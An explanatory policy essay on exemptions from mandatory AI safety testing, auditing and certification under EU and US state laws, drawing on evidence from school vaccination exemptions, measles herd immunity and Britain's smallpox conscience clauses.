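# Exemption Clauses in Mandatory Safety Testing and Certification of AI

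## What an exemption from mandatory testing is, and why laws contain them

Many school systems require proof of vaccination for admission, but the laws behind that requirement exempt some children. A child who is allergic to an ingredient in a vaccine has an incapacity-based exemption, which exists because compliance would be harmful, impossible or pointless. A child whose parents object to vaccination has an objection-based exemption, which exists because someone refuses on grounds of religion, conscience or principle. Both children can catch the disease and pass it on. When public opinion turns against vaccines, objections can become more common, but allergies do not.

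A mandate is a legal duty of this kind, with a consequence for refusing. An exemption is a rule that frees a person, company, system or activity from all or part of a mandate. The European Union and three US states have now placed mandates on developers of artificial intelligence, and their laws include exemptions. Both grounds for exemption in the school example, incapacity and objection, also apply to AI. A spam filter cannot help anyone build a weapon, so excusing its maker from a weapons test is an incapacity-based exemption. A company that withholds its safety documents because it regards forced disclosure as a breach of free speech is seeking an objection-based exemption. Some AI exemptions fit neither ground well. For example, a law may excuse every company below a certain revenue, whether or not it is able to comply.

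Testing, auditing and certification are different duties. Testing means running an AI system under set conditions and recording what it does, such as whether it gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. People in the field usually call this evaluation. An audit compares a developer's controls, records and conduct with a standard. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of a California law of September 2026, which defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that compliance with state law requires. A company can pass an audit of its procedures even if nobody outside it has tested the model. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or an organisation meets a standard, and a law can forbid sale without it.

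### The five legal forms

The ground of an exemption is the reason for excusing someone. Its form is the legal device used to excuse them, and AI law uses five such devices.

- A scope exclusion places a whole activity, such as research or defence, outside the law. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, quote the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
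- A threshold exemption frees everyone below a stated size. California's SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- A self-declared exemption takes effect when the beneficiary decides that it qualifies. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how to comply with the AI Act, a company need not engage an outside evaluator for a new model that it considers "similarly safe or safer".
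- A waiver is an exemption that an authority grants on application. The European AI Office can release a company from the AI Act's safety requirements for the largest models.
- A transitional exemption covers what existed before a date, or lasts until a date. The Illinois law known as SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but according to the National Law Review (2026) it demands no audit before January 1, 2028.

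The forms differ most in who decides. The legislature sets scope exclusions and thresholds in advance, for everybody. An official decides on waivers case by case. With a self-declared exemption, the company that benefits decides whether it qualifies. Many exemptions are not labelled as exemptions. The EU's research exclusion and California's compute threshold are both part of definitions, so a search for clauses headed "exemptions" would miss them.

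### AI mandates in late 2026

Some AI laws require a developer to evaluate its system. Others require it only to publish what it does, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it commissioned no outside test. The US states have mostly chosen publication. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces how this happened in New York and California. New York's RAISE Act originally required third-party evaluation, but that requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped before the bill was signed. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

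SB 53 can still make some testing mandatory. It requires a large developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen point out that this makes the company's own commitments legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company must therefore run any test it promises in its framework, but it chooses which tests to promise. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, describes the requirements as focused largely on public reporting. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the approach as a way to gather evidence, since companies hold most of the technical expertise and their disclosures can inform stricter rules later.

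| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Companies that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU | Evaluate models, manage serious risks, report incidents | Code of Practice since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Kodama and Chen |
| California SB 53 | Developers at 10²⁶ operations or more; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | January 1, 2026 | Kodama and Chen; Legislative Analyst's Office |
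| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, on terms close to California's | Publish a more detailed framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | Kodama and Chen |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | File company details; publish a framework; undergo an annual independent audit | Filing from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | National Law Review |
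| US federal testing | Companies that agree to it | Give the government access to models before release | Voluntary | CSIS |

The EU has gone furthest towards a duty to test, although CSIS observes that the AI Act itself does not require third-party evaluation. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to have qualified outside evaluators examine new models, with a recommended minimum of twenty business days of access before release. Signing the Code is voluntary and is one way to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. Kodama and Chen note that companies in this position may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

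The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI in listed sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery as examples. These systems will have to meet safety requirements before sale. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the start of these requirements to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

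Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, and expects it to cover only a handful of companies. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. The audit covers the company's internal controls and its substantial compliance with the Act, which requires the company to follow its own published framework, among other duties. The audit is not an independent test of the model, so a company that faithfully followed a thin framework could presumably do well in it. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

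California's two AI laws of September 2026 do not require developers to undergo audits, contrary to the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, and to designate those that qualify. Under Section 8898.4 of the final text, nothing in the chapter requires a developer to engage one, or to undergo a covered AI audit, as a condition of operating in the state. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 imposes a requirement on auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law exempts licensed accountants who meet certain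 conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules.

SB 813 gives developers an incentive to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls that phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If they do, the companies most confident of a good result will have the most reason to volunteer.

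California may adopt stronger requirements. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria up to May 1, 2027 and the deadline for the auditor registry up to December 1, 2027. It also commissioned proposals for stronger law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of November 18, describes the resulting recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies and compulsory independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

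The United States has no federal testing mandate. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to models before release, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A voluntary scheme needs no exemptions because any company can stay out. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits. It would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it in late November.

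### Reasons for exempting

Legislators and industry most readily cite cost as the reason for exemptions. Much of the expense of compliance is fixed, because a small company needs a lawyer, a safety document and an auditor just as a large one does. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argues that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. He objects more to differences between states than to audits, and his members have an interest in lighter rules. Still, the point about fixed costs is sound, and it explains the revenue tiers in California and Illinois. The argument for exempting small developers holds only as long as they build less dangerous systems. In case they do not, the EU allows regulators to designate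 a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk.

Another argument for exemptions is based on liberty, and it applies even to a company that could easily pay for testing. An audit gives an outsider access to private records, and a duty to publish compels a company to speak. A legislator who values freedom of enterprise or expression may want to excuse an unwilling developer for much the same reason that others excuse an unwilling parent. Both exemptions raise the same difficulty, because many of the people who bear the risk never agreed to it.

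Laws exclude research because prototypes change from week to week, and a full safety assessment of each version would slow the work, including research on making AI safer. Legislators therefore tend to make duties begin at sale or release. This made sense for products that could do no harm until they left the factory, but it suits AI less well, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees it. SB 53 already responds to this problem by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

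Some gaps exist because the legislature has no power to close them. Illinois can require a filing from companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the EU's compute rule applies to models deployed in the EU. Neither covers a model that a company trains and uses elsewhere, although nobody has judged it safe. A higher level of government can also take away a legislature's power to regulate. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on audits and incident reporting. Under the revision that one of its sponsors outlined on November 19, more protective state laws would remain in force.

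A mandate may also need an exemption to become law at all. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a much more demanding bill on frontier AI, in September 2024, and signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. CSIS finds that across the states, too, the most demanding bills failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. An exemption granted to get a bill enacted need not reflect where the danger lies. The concessions needed can also shrink over time. Illinois enacted the annual audit with support from both parties and parts of the industry, less than a year after California and New York had dropped outside evaluation from their own bills.

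### Why the evidence comes from vaccination

There are no data yet on how much exemptions weaken mandates in AI law. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The longest record comes from compulsory vaccination of schoolchildren. Health authorities have counted exemptions among very large numbers of pupils, year after year, while legislatures have created, tightened and abolished them at different times in different places. Researchers can therefore compare a state before and after a rule change, or compare it with a neighbour whose rules stayed the same.

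One weakness of the comparison is that the laws cover very different numbers of people or companies. Exempting one child barely changes the share of children who comply, but if a law binds only a handful of AI developers, one exemption may leave out a large part of the risk that the law was meant to control.

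## How exemptions reduce coverage

Coverage is the share of a mandate's intended targets, whether people or companies, that comply with it. An exemption lowers coverage if it excuses someone who would otherwise have complied, but not if they would have ignored the rule anyway. The US school figures contain signs of both cases.

### Exemptions and vaccination in 2025–26

In the 2025–26 school year, 4.2% of American kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, up from 3.6% the year before. That is about 155,000 children, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026). Coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was 92.4%. Exemptions rose in 41 states and the District of Columbia, and they exceeded 5% in 24 states, up from 17 in 2024–25.

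Parents' religious or personal objections account for the whole increase in vaccine exemptions. These nonmedical exemptions rose from a low of 1.9% of kindergartners in 2020–21 to 4.0% in 2025–26, according to *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) from CCF, a health policy centre at Georgetown University. Medical exemptions have stayed at about 0.2% for a decade, according to CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low*.

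Exemption rates and vaccination coverage vary widely between states. In Idaho 17.5% of kindergartners had an exemption, compared with fewer than 0.5% in Connecticut. MMR coverage ranged from 98.9% in West Virginia to 75.2% in Idaho, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026). Idaho's coverage had been 89.1% six years earlier. Scientific American's *See states’ kindergarten vaccination rates* reports that about ten states still reach 95%, the level health officials want for measles. Georgetown CCF reports that confirmed US measles cases rose from 285 in 2024 to 2,289 in 2025, and reached 2,777 in about the first eight months of 2026.

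Exemptions explain only part of the shortfall. About 280,000 kindergartners attended school in 2025–26 without proof of full MMR vaccination. Even if all 155,000 exempt children were among them, another 125,000 had neither proof nor an exemption. Some of those children were probably vaccinated but lacked the paperwork. The others violated the mandate, and their schools admitted them anyway.

From one year to the next, exemptions rose by 0.6 percentage points, but MMR coverage fell by only 0.1, from 92.5% to 92.4%. If every additional exemption had gone to a child who would otherwise have had the vaccine, and nothing else had changed, coverage would have fallen by about 0.6 points. Perhaps many of the newly exempt children were already going without the vaccine, and their parents filed a form where earlier parents had filed nothing. Or schools may have persuaded more non-exempt families to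 catch up, which would have offset a real drop in coverage caused by exemptions. National totals are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### What differences between states can show

Hijano (2026), in *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage, United States*, examined the link between exemptions and coverage more formally. The study covers the school years from 2016–17 to 2023–24, but for that period Hijano, a paediatric infectious disease specialist, only describes the trends. The statistical estimate comes from a single later year, 2024–25, and from the 39 jurisdictions with usable data. Hijano fitted a straight line through them:

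MMR coverage (%) = 96.83 − 1.08 × exemption rate (%)

Each additional percentage point of exemptions was associated with about 1.1 points less coverage (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.34). Exemption rates accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in coverage between states. The fitted line also matches the following year's data fairly well. At an exemption rate of 4.2%, it predicts coverage of 92.3%, and the actual national figure was 92.4%. For Idaho, it predicts 77.9%, and the actual figure was 75.2%.

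A slope close to one is roughly what simple counting would produce, since coverage falls by one point if one child in a hundred is exempt and goes without the vaccine. Hijano acknowledges that the reporting system ties the two variables closely together. The estimate still indicates that exemptions mostly correspond to missing vaccinations and that states with many exemptions do not make up the loss elsewhere.

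Hijano's regression does not show what would happen if a legislature abolished the exemption. Some parents would vaccinate, but others might look for a doctor willing to sign a medical exemption, teach their children at home or ignore the law. Public opinion may also affect both exemption laws and coverage. A state where many people distrust vaccines is likely to have lenient exemption laws, and it would probably have low coverage even under strict ones. The regression includes no other variables, so it cannot separate the effect of exemptions from the effects of income, access to doctors or the strictness of enforcement. It also gives a small state as much weight as a large one. Hijano states that the analysis does not establish causation.

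The national trend is another reason for caution. On Hijano's figures, MMR coverage fell by 3.3 points between 2018–19 and 2023–24, while exemptions rose by 0.8 points. Given the slope between states, that rise would account for a loss of only about 0.9 points. When the pandemic interrupted routine medical care and schools' checks on vaccination, coverage fell by one to two points in a single year and did not recover afterwards. Before-and-after comparisons within one state are more likely to isolate the effect of exemptions.

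### The coverage needed to stop measles

Even a small fall in vaccination coverage, from 95% to 92%, matters because measles spreads so easily that only a narrow margin separates outbreaks that die out from those that grow. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) explains the standard way to calculate that margin.

The calculation starts from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the number of people whom a typical infectious person would infect if nobody were immune. Suppose that a share v of the population has had the vaccine, and that the vaccine prevents transmission in a share E of those who receive it. The immune share is then v × E, and everyone else, 1 − vE, can still catch the disease. If people mix at random, each case now infects R0 × (1 − vE) others. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below one:

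R0 × (1 − vE) < 1, which rearranges to v > (1 − 1/R0) / E

The right-hand side is the critical coverage. For measles, researchers often cite an R0 of 12 to 18, so 15 is a reasonable middle value. CDC's *Measles Vaccine Recommendations* gives the effectiveness of two doses as 97%. That figure measures protection against the disease, while the formula requires protection against transmission, but it is adequate here. With these values, the critical coverage is (1 − 1/15) / 0.97 ≈ 0.962, so about 96% of the population needs the vaccine.

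That leaves room for 3.8% to go without it, for any reason. The national exemption rate of 4.2% already exceeds this, even without counting children who are out of compliance and have no exemption. The comparison is rough, since kindergartners also mix with older children and adults, and an exemption may cover some other vaccine. Still, it explains why epidemiologists worry about a rate that looks tiny.

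The threshold is less precise than the formula implies. Critical coverage is 94.5% with an R0 of 12 and 97.4% with an R0 of 18. A systematic review, *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles* (2017), collected 58 estimates and found that they vary more widely than the usual range. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage*, a study of European targets, gives critical coverage of 88% to 100% for R0 values from 6 to 19 and an effectiveness of 95%. If R0 were 15 and effectiveness were below 93.3%, even vaccinating everybody, with no exemptions, would not be enough. Fine and colleagues therefore advise managers of vaccination programmes to distrust target thresholds and aim for 100%, knowing that they will fall short.

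They also describe an incentive that works against any successful mandate. When nearly everyone else has had the vaccine, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to catch the disease, so a parent who thinks only of that child has less reason to accept even a small burden or side effect and more reason to seek an exemption. If enough parents do this, coverage falls and unvaccinated children lose that protection.

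### Why the average misleads

The formula assumes random mixing, but children mostly meet others from their own school and neighbourhood. Suppose 4% of pupils are exempt and the rest are vaccinated. If the exemptions are spread evenly, every school has 96% coverage, and with the values above each measles case infects about 1.03 others, barely enough to sustain an outbreak.

If the same number of exemptions were concentrated in one-fifth of the schools, 20% of the pupils there would be exempt and nobody elsewhere would be, but the overall rate would still be 4%. If pupils mixed only within their own schools, each case in the affected schools would infect about 3.4 others, enough for a fast-growing outbreak, while each case in the remaining schools would infect fewer than 0.5. Children do mix between schools to some extent, so actual transmission would fall somewhere between these extremes,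 but an official who saw only the 4% rate would not know whether the exemptions were concentrated or spread evenly.

Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, measured the effect of clustering in a computer model. They built artificial populations of 100,000 people, set R0 at 15 and introduced one infected person, running each scenario 10,000 times. With 95% of people immune and the rest scattered at random, outbreaks almost never happened. With moderate clustering the probability rose to 7%, and with strong clustering to 23%. At 85% immunity, strong clustering multiplied the probability of an outbreak by only 1.4, because outbreaks were already likely. Clustering therefore raised the risk proportionally more when average immunity was high.

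The effect of clustering depends on how far people travel. Strong clustering raised the immunity needed from 93.3% to 96.1% with the short-range contacts typical of the southern Chinese communities in the model, but only to 94.6% with contact distances from American mobile phone data. The phone data may not represent five-year-olds well, since their contacts are probably more local.

Outbreaks in the United States fit the pattern. Truelove and colleagues cite a 2014 outbreak of 380 measles cases in an Amish community in Ohio, where coverage may have been as low as 8% even though more than 92% of the state's kindergartners had been vaccinated. In early 2025, measles spread through a close-knit community in West Texas. *Notes from the Field*, a public health report on the first weeks, puts kindergarten coverage in the affected counties at 77.3% to 94.6%, compared with 93.2% statewide. It reports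 that 201 of the 207 people with confirmed measles had no record of vaccination or an unknown status.

The statewide Texas figure did not show the steady rise in exemptions at particular schools. *Conscientious vaccination exemptions in kindergarten to eighth-grade children across Texas schools* (Morrison, Castro and Meyers, 2020) found that between 2012 and 2018, the share of schools where more than 3% of pupils had conscientious exemptions rose from 2% to 6% among public schools and from 20% to 26% among private schools.

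Individual outbreaks could be unrepresentative, so epidemiologists have also tested whether exemptions and disease cluster in the same places. *Geographic clustering of nonmedical exemptions to school immunization requirements* (2008) used a statistical scan of Michigan data from 1993 to 2004 to find groups of census tracts (small areas defined for the census) with unusually high rates of either. It found 23 clusters of exemptions and 6 clusters of pertussis, or whooping cough. The odds of being in a pertussis cluster were 3.0 times as high for tracts inside an exemption cluster as for tracts outside. Adjusting for population density, poverty, family size, ethnicity and the proportion of young children reduced the ratio to 2.7.

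In California the overlap was similar, but the practical effect looked smaller. *Nonmedical vaccine exemptions and pertussis in California, 2010* (Atwell, Van Otterloo and colleagues, 2013) covers a year with 9,120 pertussis cases, the most since 1947. Tracts inside exemption clusters had about 2.5 times the odds of lying in a pertussis cluster, but their rate of disease was only 20% higher than outside. Atwell and colleagues call the clustering of exemptions one of several possible factors, alongside better diagnosis and the fading protection of the pertussis vaccine. When a vaccine wears off, people who complied with the mandate also fall ill and spread the disease, so exemptions account for a smaller share of cases. Both studies compare areas, so neither can establish that the exempt children were the ones who fell ill or passed the infection on.

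### Weighting coverage by risk

Clusters with similarly low vaccination coverage can differ in importance. Moon, Marathe and Vullikanti (2023), in *Are all underimmunized measles clusters equally critical?*, simulated measles outbreaks in Virginia, where they had identified three clusters of under-immunised zip codes. Outbreak size varied vastly with features such as a cluster's size and location.

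Fine and colleagues give a simplified example of the same point. Suppose each case in a high-risk group infects five others in the group, and each case in a low-risk group infects one. The standard formula gives a vaccination target of 80% of the whole population, assuming a perfect vaccine. In theory, vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone would be enough. If that group made up a tenth of the population, this could prevent an outbreak with total coverage of 8%. Vaccinating everyone except the high-risk group would give 90% coverage but would not prevent an outbreak.

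AI regulation resembles this example more than an ordinary kindergarten. The few companies that build the most capable models differ greatly in what their systems can do, how many people use them and how carefully the companies control them. If a regulator reported that 80% of developers had passed a safety test, readers would learn very little about how much of the risk had been covered. Risk-weighted coverage is more informative, because it measures the share of total risk posed by the developers or systems that comply.

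In a hypothetical case, five developers account for 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the total risk, and testing halves the risk it covers. The remaining risk is then 100% minus half the share of risk that testing covers.

| Who is exempt | Developers tested | Risk-weighted coverage | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The smallest (5% of the risk) | 80% | 95% | 52.5% |
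| The largest (40% of the risk) | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| The three smallest (35% of the risk) | 40% | 65% | 67.5% |

Exempting any one of the five developers leaves head-count coverage at 80%, but exempting the smallest adds 2.5 points to the remaining risk, while exempting the largest adds 20. Exempting the three smallest adds slightly less risk than exempting the largest alone, although it leaves two companies tested instead of four. This ranking does not depend on the assumption that testing removes half the risk. If testing removed only a tenth, every gap would shrink to a fifth of its size, and the choice of whom to exempt would matter less than the quality of the test.

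Risk-weighted coverage depends on each company's share of the total danger from AI, which nobody can yet measure with confidence. Regulators have to rely on substitutes such as training compute, revenue or the number of users, and these can be badly wrong about a particular developer. An exemption can also change the shares, because a company freed from testing may take more risks, or dangerous work may move to it. Companies with the most to hide also have the most reason to seek exemptions, which would push risk-weighted coverage below the percentage of companies covered.

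### Where the comparison with vaccination fails

AI testing has no known equivalent of the herd immunity threshold, a level of coverage above which the remaining untested systems become harmless. A vaccinated child protects an exempt classmate by not passing on the infection, but testing one company's model does not make a rival's untested model any safer. There may be some spillover, for example when testers publish a flaw that several models share, or when a company builds its product on a model that someone else has tested. A legislature therefore cannot assume that the first few per cent of exemptions will do no harm, as it almost can with a disease whose critical coverage is well below 100%. It also should not expect protection to collapse suddenly at some particular point. In the simple model above, each exemption reduces protection in proportion to the risk of the developer it exempts.

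Small numbers also limit what researchers can learn from the data. The kindergarten figures cover more than three million children a year, so a rise from 3.6% to 4.2% is a meaningful trend. Among five developers, coverage by head count can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, and each step reflects one company's circumstances. Researchers cannot expect a trend fitted to five companies to predict the sixth, so they will have to examine what each exempted company builds and what the test would have found.

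A vaccine also acts on the body directly, whereas a test of an AI model produces information, which reduces risk only if the test can detect the danger and someone then fixes, restricts or withholds the model. If a mandate requires testing but nobody has to act on the results, coverage can be complete while the risk stays almost unchanged. Decades of data support the 97% figure, but the 50% in the example is invented because no established figure exists.

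Refusing a vaccine and avoiding AI testing also differ in who is harmed. Unvaccinated people made up most of the known measles cases in West Texas, so families that refuse a vaccine bear much of the danger themselves, along with infants and others who cannot have it. That gives these families some reason to reconsider when an outbreak is near. An AI company that avoids testing keeps the savings, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Lawsuits and lost customers may make the company pay for part of the harm, but usually only after it has happened.

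## How application rules and repeals change the number of exemptions

A legislature can change how many people use an exemption without changing who qualifies, by making it easier or harder to apply. It can also abolish the exemption. Britain relaxed its procedure for vaccination exemptions in 1908, several US states tightened theirs in the 2010s, and a few have abolished nonmedical exemptions. Researchers can compare the number of exemptions in each place before and after the change.

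### Britain's conscience clause

England and Wales made smallpox vaccination of infants compulsory in 1853. Under an 1867 Act, parents who neglected it faced a fine of 20 shillings, and another 20 shillings if they disobeyed a magistrate's order. Opposition grew despite these penalties. *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’* (Newsom Kerr, 2025), a history of the doctors who campaigned for vaccination, reports that the share of infants who went unvaccinated rose from under 5% in 1873 to roughly a third by the end of the century.

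The Vaccination Act of 1898 introduced an objection-based exemption. To get it, a parent had to satisfy two justices or a salaried magistrate, within four months of the child's birth, that they conscientiously believed vaccination would harm the child's health. This exemption was a waiver because an official decided each case. Francis Bond, a doctor who ran the main pro-vaccination society, supported the exemption because he thought prosecutions only helped the anti-vaccination movement. According to Newsom Kerr, Bond expected the application to screen out indifferent parents, whom the authorities could still prosecute.

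Early results seemed to support Bond. Hansard (1902), the record of proceedings in Parliament, gives 500,314 successful first vaccinations in 1898, 669,349 in 1899 and 677,655 in 1900. Vaccinations rose by about a third in the first full year of the exemption. Parents obtained 203,413 exemption certificates in 1898, but only 32,341 in 1899 and 39,839 in 1900. The number of certificates was high in 1898 because for four months parents could apply for any child already born, as a minister explained in Hansard (1904).

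Other things changed alongside the new exemption. *The Government and Vaccination*, an 1899 editorial in the medical weekly The Hospital, reported that demand for glycerinated lymph, a vaccine preparation, had forced the government to enlarge its production staff. A smallpox epidemic in London in 1901 also gave parents another reason to vaccinate. Still, coverage can rise under a demanding exemption procedure. In London, the share of children with no final vaccination record fell from 33.0% of births in 1898 to 18.9% in 1905, according to London County Council (1913), while certificates stayed at around 1%.

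Magistrates applied the test unevenly. *Annotations* (1902), also in The Hospital, describes a rule that applicants had to show grounds specific to their own child, not just a general objection to vaccination. In Hansard (1907), John Burns, the minister responsible, cited a chairman at Dorchester who had turned down several parents in one sitting and said he would never grant a certificate. Parents also had to attend court, where magistrates often demanded a birth certificate that cost 2 shillings and 7 pence.

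Burns's Vaccination Act of 1907 kept the same ground for exemption but removed the magistrate's decision, which turned the waiver into a self-declared exemption. From January 1, 1908, a parent only had to sign a declaration before a justice or a commissioner for oaths, pay a fee of one or two shillings and deliver the paper to the vaccination officer within seven days.

Vaccination exemptions nearly tripled within a year, from 57,675 in 1907 to 162,799 in 1908, and reached 275,929 in 1912 (Hansard, 1914). They rose from 6.3% of births in 1907 to 31.6% in 1912 (Hansard, 1913). These figures count exemptions by the year officers received them. Hansard's *vaccination exemptions* instead follows the children born in each year, so readers can calculate what happened to each group.

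| Year of birth | Vaccinated | Exempt | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 75.4% | 4.0% | 20.7% |
| 1905 | 75.9% | 4.8% | 19.4% |
| 1906 | 73.5% | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| 1907 | 70.9% | 8.4% | 20.7% |
| 1908 | 63.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| 1909 (provisional) | 59.8% | 21.6% | 18.6% |

Between the 1906 and 1909 birth years, exemptions rose by 15.8 percentage points and vaccination fell by 13.6. Most of the new exemptions seem to have gone to families who would have vaccinated under the old, harder procedure. If they had gone to parents who already ignored the law, the last column would have shrunk sharply and vaccination would have held steady. The last column overstates neglect because it includes babies who died before anyone could vaccinate them, but this hardly affects the comparison. In London, too, exemptions rose from 1.5% of births in 1906 to 20.0% in 1912, while the share with no final record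 barely changed, from 21.2% to 20.9%.

Sir John Batty Tuke, a Member of Parliament who opposed the 1907 bill, argued that sincere objectors were few and already willing to take some trouble to get an exemption, and that the new declaration would attract careless parents with no settled view. He expected vaccination to fall to 50% or lower. Burns replied that similar warnings in 1898 had proved wrong. By 1911 the national vaccination rate was 52.3%, according to the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Wandsworth, Metropolitan Borough*.

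Smallpox had also become rare, with only 21 deaths in England and Wales in 1906, so parents had less to fear from leaving a child unvaccinated. Exemptions had begun to rise before 1908, perhaps partly because the Home Secretary had told magistrates in May 1906 to be more reasonable. Those causes could explain a gradual increase, but they could hardly explain why exemptions nearly tripled in the first year of the new procedure.

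The increase also lasted. Among children born in 1920, declarations of objection outnumbered vaccinations by 416,306 to 378,414 (Hansard, 1926). Declarations dipped in the early 1920s but reached 47.4% of births in 1932 (Hansard, 1934).

### Easy and difficult procedures in the United States

A century later, epidemiologists compared American states that made exemptions easy to get with states that made them difficult. *Vaccination Policies and Rates of Exemption from Immunization, 2005–2011* (Omer, Richards and colleagues, 2012) graded each state on four details of its procedure: whether a standard form was enough or the parent had to write a letter, whether the parent could get the form at school or had to go to the health department, whether a notary had to witness it, and whether a letter needed prescribed wording.

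Over the six school years from 2005–06 to 2010–11, nonmedical exemption rates were 2.31 times as high in states where exemptions were easy to get as in states where they were difficult to get (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.85). By 2011 the rates were 3.3% in easy states, 2.0% in medium states and 1.3% in difficult states. States that accepted philosophical objections had 2.54 times the rate of states that accepted only religious ones. The two ratios are similar in size, but they do not separate the effect of the type of objection accepted from the effect of the effort required, because the two overlap.

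An earlier analysis by Omer's group, *Nonmedical exemptions to school immunization requirements* (2006), also linked easy exemption procedures to whooping cough. It used exemption rates from 1991 to 2004 and cases from 1986 to 2004 among people aged 18 or younger. After adjustment for demographic differences, the incidence of whooping cough was 1.53 times as high in states that granted exemptions easily (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.14) and 1.48 times as high in states that allowed personal belief exemptions (1.03 to 2.13).

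Neither analysis proves that the paperwork caused the difference, since distrust of vaccines can lead to both easy procedures and many exemptions. The British case is stronger evidence that it did, because the procedure changed while the country and the ground for exemption stayed the same. In both kinds of evidence, exemptions were roughly two to three times as common under the easier procedure.

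Difficult application procedures kept exemption rates low more reliably than they slowed the growth in exemptions. In the 2006 analysis, exemptions rose significantly only in states with easy procedures and in states that allowed personal belief exemptions. In the later period, they rose at every level of difficulty, by 13% a year where procedures were easy, 18% where they were moderately difficult and 8% where they were difficult. They grew by 20% a year in states that accepted only religious objections and by 10% in states that accepted philosophical ones. Some parents with secular objections may have learned to describe them as religious, although growth in the religious-only states also looks large because their rates started low.

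Procedural difficulty probably deters AI developers from claiming exemptions less than it deters parents. Having to visit the health department can dissuade a busy parent with only mild doubts, but a company that could save months of testing will not abandon its claim to avoid notarising a form. In the British procedure, the magistrate's power to refuse a claim is more relevant to such a company than the inconvenience, but the British figures do not separate the effects of the two.

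### Adding a step to the application

Before California abolished nonmedical exemptions from vaccination, it tried requiring counselling for parents who wanted one. Under AB 2109, in force from 2014, they needed a signed statement that a health care practitioner had explained the benefits and risks of vaccination. Governor Jerry Brown had the state add a box to the form that parents with religious objections could tick to skip the signature.

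In *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions*, Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues (2019) report that California's nonmedical exemptions fell slightly in 2014 and suggest that the counselling rule may have caused this. The exemption rate was 2.4% in 2015. Nobody can say how long any effect would have lasted, because the repeal replaced the rule after about two years.

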